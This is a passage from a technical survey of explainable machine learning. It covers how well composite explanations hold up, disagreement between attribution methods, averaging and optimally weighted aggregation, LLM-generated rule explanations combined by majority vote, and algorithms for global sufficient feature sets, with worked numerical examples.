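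*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) defines a measure close to L3, called "mirrored" neighbourhood fidelity. It takes one real input and tests how well the explanations of points around it work there, whereas the usual neighbourhood fidelity tests one explanation on points around the input it came from. The mirrored version fits cases where an input borrows the explanation of a nearby one, as new inputs do in ExplainReduce. It also evaluates the model only on real inputs, which avoids scoring an explanation on people who could not exist.

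The strongest test of a composite's faithfulness is to intervene on the supposed cause. The researcher should keep the altered input realistic and use the composite to predict the result in advance. Intervening on one input tests only its local explanation, so testing the composite requires inputs chosen at random from each mode. If the model supposedly relies on a source tag in a group of photographs, the researcher should erase the tag from a random selection of them, without excluding those with unclear heatmaps.

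Testing the composite on more inputs puts a tighter bound on its error rate. If it predicts the effect correctly for 30 out of 30 random inputs from a mode, it could still be wrong for up to about 10% of that mode, at 95% confidence. Lowering this bound to 1% takes about 300 correct predictions in a row. This is feasible for most modes, since running the model on an altered input takes little compute once someone has worked out how to make the alteration. For a mode that contains 1% of the inputs, finding 300 examples means searching through roughly 30,000 inputs.

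## When the composite is more reliable than its parts

A composite can be better than the local explanations behind it. ExplainReduce's five surrogates, for example, sometimes had a lower loss than the 500 they came from. An average can also be more accurate than the explanations that go into it if their errors differ. Averaging over many inputs leaves a method's bias in place, but another method may have a different bias. One way to improve a composite is therefore to explain each input with several methods and average those explanations before combining the results across inputs.

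### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use tools such as LIME and SHAP at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards refusal and another counted it against refusal. Nearly all thought that the numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

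Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement is the same share, but it counts only the features that hold the same position in both. If one explanation's top three features are, in order, income, debts and age, and another's are debts, income and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is zero.

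They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, so one method tended to rank low the features that the other ranked high. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, agreement depended on the units. LIME and a SHAP estimator had a rank correlation of 0.90 over superpixels, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001 over single pixels.

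Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the feature values, but the two pairs consistently disagreed with each other. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad estimate slopes, while the other two methods multiply slopes by how far a feature is from some baseline. Both kinds of estimate can be correct for the same model, as in the switch model, but an average of the two would measure neither quantity, so averaging makes sense only for methods that estimate the same one.

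In a separate study, people who work with explanations saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. So in practice, the alternative to averaging is often an arbitrary choice of one method.

### Why an average beats a typical method

An average is at least as accurate as a method chosen at random, as Rieger and Hansen (2019) show in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*. They suppose that a true explanation exists. For one feature, let t be its true attribution, e_j the value from method j, and ē the average over the methods. Then

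average of (e_j − t)² = (ē − t)² + average of (e_j − ē)²

The cross term in the expansion is zero because the differences from ē add up to zero. The last term, which measures how much the methods disagree, is never negative, so the squared error of the average is at most the average squared error of the methods. The gap between the two errors equals the last term.

Suppose the true value is 0.30 and three methods give 0.10, 0.40 and 0.55. Their average is 0.35, with a squared error of 0.0025. The three methods' squared errors average 0.0375, and the smallest is 0.01, so the average is more accurate than even the best method. But if the methods give 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, all three values are too high, so averaging cannot cancel their errors. The average is then 0.55, with a squared error of 0.0625, which is still below the methods' mean squared error of 0.0775 but well above the best method's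 0.01.

How much averaging helps depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose m methods have errors that average zero, each with variance s², and any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

(m · s² + m(m − 1) · r · s²) / m² = s² · (r + (1 − r)/m)

With s² = 1, r = 0.5 and m = 5, the variance of the average is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. Doubling the number of methods to ten lowers the variance only to 0.55, and adding more can never bring it below 0.5. Adding a method that makes different kinds of mistakes therefore reduces the variance more than adding several variants of one already in the average.

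Rieger and Hansen averaged five kinds of heatmap on photographs from the ImageNet benchmark. They scored each heatmap by removing the image segments it ranked highest first and measuring how quickly the network's output fell. For the network ResNet101, the average scored 81.1 and the best single method 77.8. The gain was only 0.5 points for VGG19, and for ResNet50 the average tied with Guided Backpropagation. On MNIST's handwritten digits, averaging was about as good as the best single methods. Rieger and Hansen suggest that the methods differ less on easy tasks, which would fit the formula. All five methods use gradients, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

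Averaging also made explanations harder to manipulate. In another experiment, the researchers altered images almost invisibly so that their heatmaps would resemble those of different images. This raised the correlation with the target heatmap by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods but by only 0.54 for an average of three, even though the researchers designed the attack against the average.

### Giving better methods more weight

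An equal average gives a poor method as much influence as a good one. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead choose the weights separately for each prediction. They need no hypothetical true explanation, because they can measure error on the model itself. One of their measures, infidelity, subtracts a random change I from the input and checks whether the attributions φ predict the change in output:

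infidelity = average over I of (I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The weights w must be non-negative and add up to 1. The infidelity of the weighted average is then

Σ w_i · w_j · G_ij, summed over all pairs of methods

where G_ij is the average product of the errors that methods i and j make on the same changes. A standard solver can find the best weights quickly.

Suppose two methods have infidelities of 1 and 2. If their errors are unrelated (G_12 = 0), the best weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the combined infidelity is 0.67. If G_12 is 1, it is best to give all the weight to the better method, which leaves the infidelity at 1. Equal weights would raise it to 1.25, so a plain average can be less faithful than the better method alone.

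Decker and colleagues set the weights for each image using 50 random changes and tested them on 200 new changes. For seven methods applied to the network DenseNet121, the optimised average had an infidelity of 2.39, compared with 2.60 for the best single method, SmoothGrad, and 2.66 for the plain average. The optimised average also did best on tests that blanked out pixels in other ways, but the gain over SmoothGrad is modest and requires running all seven methods.

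The result also depends on what the weights are chosen to achieve. Choosing them for stability under small changes to the input gave an infidelity of 2.68, slightly worse than that of the plain average. Stability alone is a risky target because a method can be stable by hardly responding to the model, as the randomisation test showed for Guided Backpropagation.

No choice of weights can correct an error that all the methods make in the same direction. If the true value is 0.30 and the methods give 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, every weighted average lies between 0.40 and 0.70. Decker and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness common to all the methods can carry over to the composite, and they recommend a diverse set of methods.

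Attributions in different units need another approach. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor using only how each one ranks the features. For each input, they score the three explanations for complexity, stability and faithfulness, and give each a weight that depends on how close its scores are to the best and worst of the three. From each explanation, a feature earns 1 point for first place, 1/4 for second, 1/9 for third and so on, multiplied by the explanation's weight. The table shows each explanation's average place for ten German loan applicants, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

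| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Chatterjee and colleagues aimed to avoid the worst score on any measure, and here they succeeded. But SHAP was more stable than the combined explanation on all five of their datasets, and none of the table's differences in faithfulness is statistically significant. On another credit dataset, the combined explanation tied with Anchor for last place on faithfulness. The combining rule also mattered greatly. When they replaced the points with a voting rule based on pairwise contests between features, the combined explanation came last on complexity for all five German applicants in that test. The evidence suggests that the combined explanation is a reasonable compromise between methods, but it doesn't show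 that it beats all of them.

### A majority vote among written explanations

Explanations can also differ because many models fit the same data about equally well. Statisticians call such a group of models a Rashomon set. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, applies the idea to explanations written by a language model. Li wants explanations that are close to the true relationships in the data, whereas the other methods in this section explain the workings of one fixed model.

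The argument begins with a theorem about single explanations. Suppose the predictions that follow from an explanation are on average almost as good as those of the true relationship, with losses that differ by at most ε. Suppose also that in some region of inputs the explanation's loss is higher by at least δ on average. If the population changes so that a share λ of it now comes from that region, and the rest stays as before, then

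extra loss ≥ λ · δ − ε

With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.2, the extra loss is at least 0.09. An explanation can therefore look excellent until a rare group of inputs becomes common.

Li's method, RashomonLLM, produces many explanations by repeating three steps. A language model writes rules from labelled examples, uses the rules to make predictions, and revises them after seeing its errors. Each run starts from a differently worded prompt and hides a random fifth of the features in each round. The method then splits all the explanations into single claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk of losing a customer who joined recently." It matches claims with the same meaning and keeps those found in more than half of the explanations.

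The summary is also a single explanation, so the theorem applies to it too. Li replies that the region where the summary is wrong should shrink as the number of independent explanations grows, and that the method is claimed to be useful only on the original population. The first reply requires the explanations to be independent. If each of five independent explanations has a 30% chance of containing the same false claim, the claim passes the vote 16% of the time, or about 0.1% with 50 explanations. But the explanations all come from one language model and one dataset, so they may well contain the same mistakes.

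Voting can also remove a true claim about a small group of customers if few explanations mention it, just as it can drop a less common mechanism from a merged circuit. The theorem implies that such omissions can happen.

Li tested the method on logs from a live-streaming platform, using it to predict whether a viewer would click on a stream. Half of the examples were clicks. The language model was right 65.0% of the time without an explanation, 75.5% with one explanation, 76.5% with a summary of ten and 77.1% with a summary of 50. Summarising 100 brought no further gain. Most of the improvement came from having one good explanation, and the vote over 50 added 1.6 points. Only the summaries beat the best specialised model, which reached 76.1%. Removing the feature that the explanation ranked highest lowered accuracy by 25.1 points for one explanation and 27.3 for 50, which suggests that the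 larger set also identified important features slightly better.

### Feature sets that settle the output on average

For some kinds of explanation, an average over all inputs is easier to compute than the explanation of a single input. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study sufficient feature sets. A set S is sufficient for an input x if an input z that shares x's values on S, but is otherwise random, gets the same output with probability at least δ:

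v(S, x) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

The global version requires only that the average over inputs reaches δ:

V(S) = average of v(S, x) over all x ≥ δ

Suppose a bank refuses applicants who have both a low income and debts, and approves everyone else. The four combinations of income and debt are equally common. The table shows the probability that another applicant with the same known features gets the same decision.

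| Applicant | Decision | Nothing known | Debts known | Income known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no debts | Approve | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High income, debts | Approve | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Low income, no debts | Approve | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Low income, debts | Refuse | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |

For the applicant with a high income and debts, learning about the debts lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.5, but the average probability never falls when we add a feature. Suppose a group of applicants have the same known features, and let p be the fraction the bank approves. Two random members get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Splitting the group by another feature cannot lower the average of this quantity, because the decisions within the subgroups are at least as uniform on average.

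This property, called monotonicity, makes a simple algorithm work. The algorithm starts with all the features and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers V the least, as long as V stays at or above δ. When no single feature can be removed, no group can be either, since removing more features would lower V at least as much. The result is subset-minimal, meaning that no proper subset of it keeps V at or above δ.

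The same algorithm can fail for a single input. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two rare conditions are both present or both absent, and each condition independently occurs in 10% of inputs. For an input with both conditions, the probability that the output is 1 is 1 if we know both are present, but only 0.1 if we know just one is. With δ = 0.8, the algorithm would therefore keep both conditions, even though the empty set is enough, because a random input gets the output 1 with probability 0.82.

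Bassan and colleagues prove that for a decision tree with independent features, the algorithm finds a subset-minimal global set in polynomial time. Earlier researchers had shown that the same problem for a single input is NP-hard, even for decision trees. A similar contrast holds for neural networks and sets of trees if the average is taken over a fixed dataset.

A subset-minimal set may not be the smallest possible, and a model can have an enormous number of subset-minimal sets, so two people may get different answers. Bassan and colleagues can guarantee only an approximation to the smallest global set, but for a single input they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a bounded approximation unless P equals NP. The global guarantee assumes independent features. It is also weaker than it could be because V is supermodular, meaning that a feature can add more once others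 are known. In the bank example, knowing the income adds 0.125 on its own and 0.25 once the debts are known. Feature coverage in SP-LIME has the opposite property, submodularity, so greedy selection has a better guarantee there.

The global problem is easier partly because it requires less. Knowing the income gives an average of 0.75 across all applicants but only 0.5 for those with a low income, so the global set can be of little use to a particular applicant.

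These algorithms also don't build the global set from finished local explanations. They evaluate V directly by running the model, and merging local sets could give the wrong answer. With δ = 0.75, the smallest sufficient set is empty for the first three applicants in the table and contains both features for the fourth. Keeping only the features that most applicants need gives the empty set, whose average of 0.625 is below δ, while keeping every feature that any applicant needs gives both, which is more than necessary. The correct global set contains one feature, either income or debts, and is not a minimal set for any of the four applicants.

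### Interactions that sparse data hide

When there are many features, averaging over a fixed dataset leaves out most possible inputs. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, and a dataset of 1,000 contains at most 0.1% of them. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* therefore runs the model on artificial inputs from the whole input space. It aims to find the set of at most k features with the lowest error, where the error of a set is 1 − V.

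Adding features one at a time can miss combinations, even with plenty of data. In a test called the Synergy Trap, one feature forces the output to 1 when it is on. When it is off, the output depends on whether an even or odd number of features in a hidden group are on. The error is 0.375 with no features and 0.25 with only the first feature. Adding part of the hidden group doesn't reduce it further, but adding the whole group reduces it to zero. With at least three features allowed, a greedy search stopped at 0.25 in 28 of 30 runs.

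The new algorithm avoids the trap by measuring joint effects directly. It codes the two outputs as +1 and −1 and writes the model as a sum of terms, called a Fourier expansion, in which each term depends on a particular group of features. For independent features,

V(S) = (1 + W(S)) / 2

where W(S) is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that use only features in S. In the bank example there are four terms, one constant, one for income, one for debts and one for the two together. Each has a squared coefficient of 0.25. Knowing only the income gives W = 0.5 and V = 0.75, as in the table. The algorithm estimates the large coefficients by running the model on pairs of related inputs, drops features with little influence, and then tries every set of up to k of the rest.

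The error of the resulting set is within a tolerance ε of the lowest possible for k features, with a probability that the user chooses. The proof requires independent features with finitely many values, each of which has some chance of occurring. It works for any model with two outputs that the user can run on chosen inputs.

The algorithm found the full solution in all 40 runs of the Synergy Trap. On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, it found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy search. The practical difference was small, since the greedy search's error was never more than 0.018 above the lowest. The measured results were much better than the guarantee, which was weak because the experiments used a tolerance of 0.35 and the error can't exceed 0.5. With five features allowed, the algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes per run on the five datasets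 with reported times, while the greedy search took less than a second.

The more serious limitation is that the method treats the tests as independent. For a network trained on COMPAS, the best set of three tests is whether a defendant is over 31, whether they are under 25, and whether they have more than two prior offences. Two random defendants with the same three results get different predictions 14% of the time, but this average includes defendants who are both over 31 and under 25.
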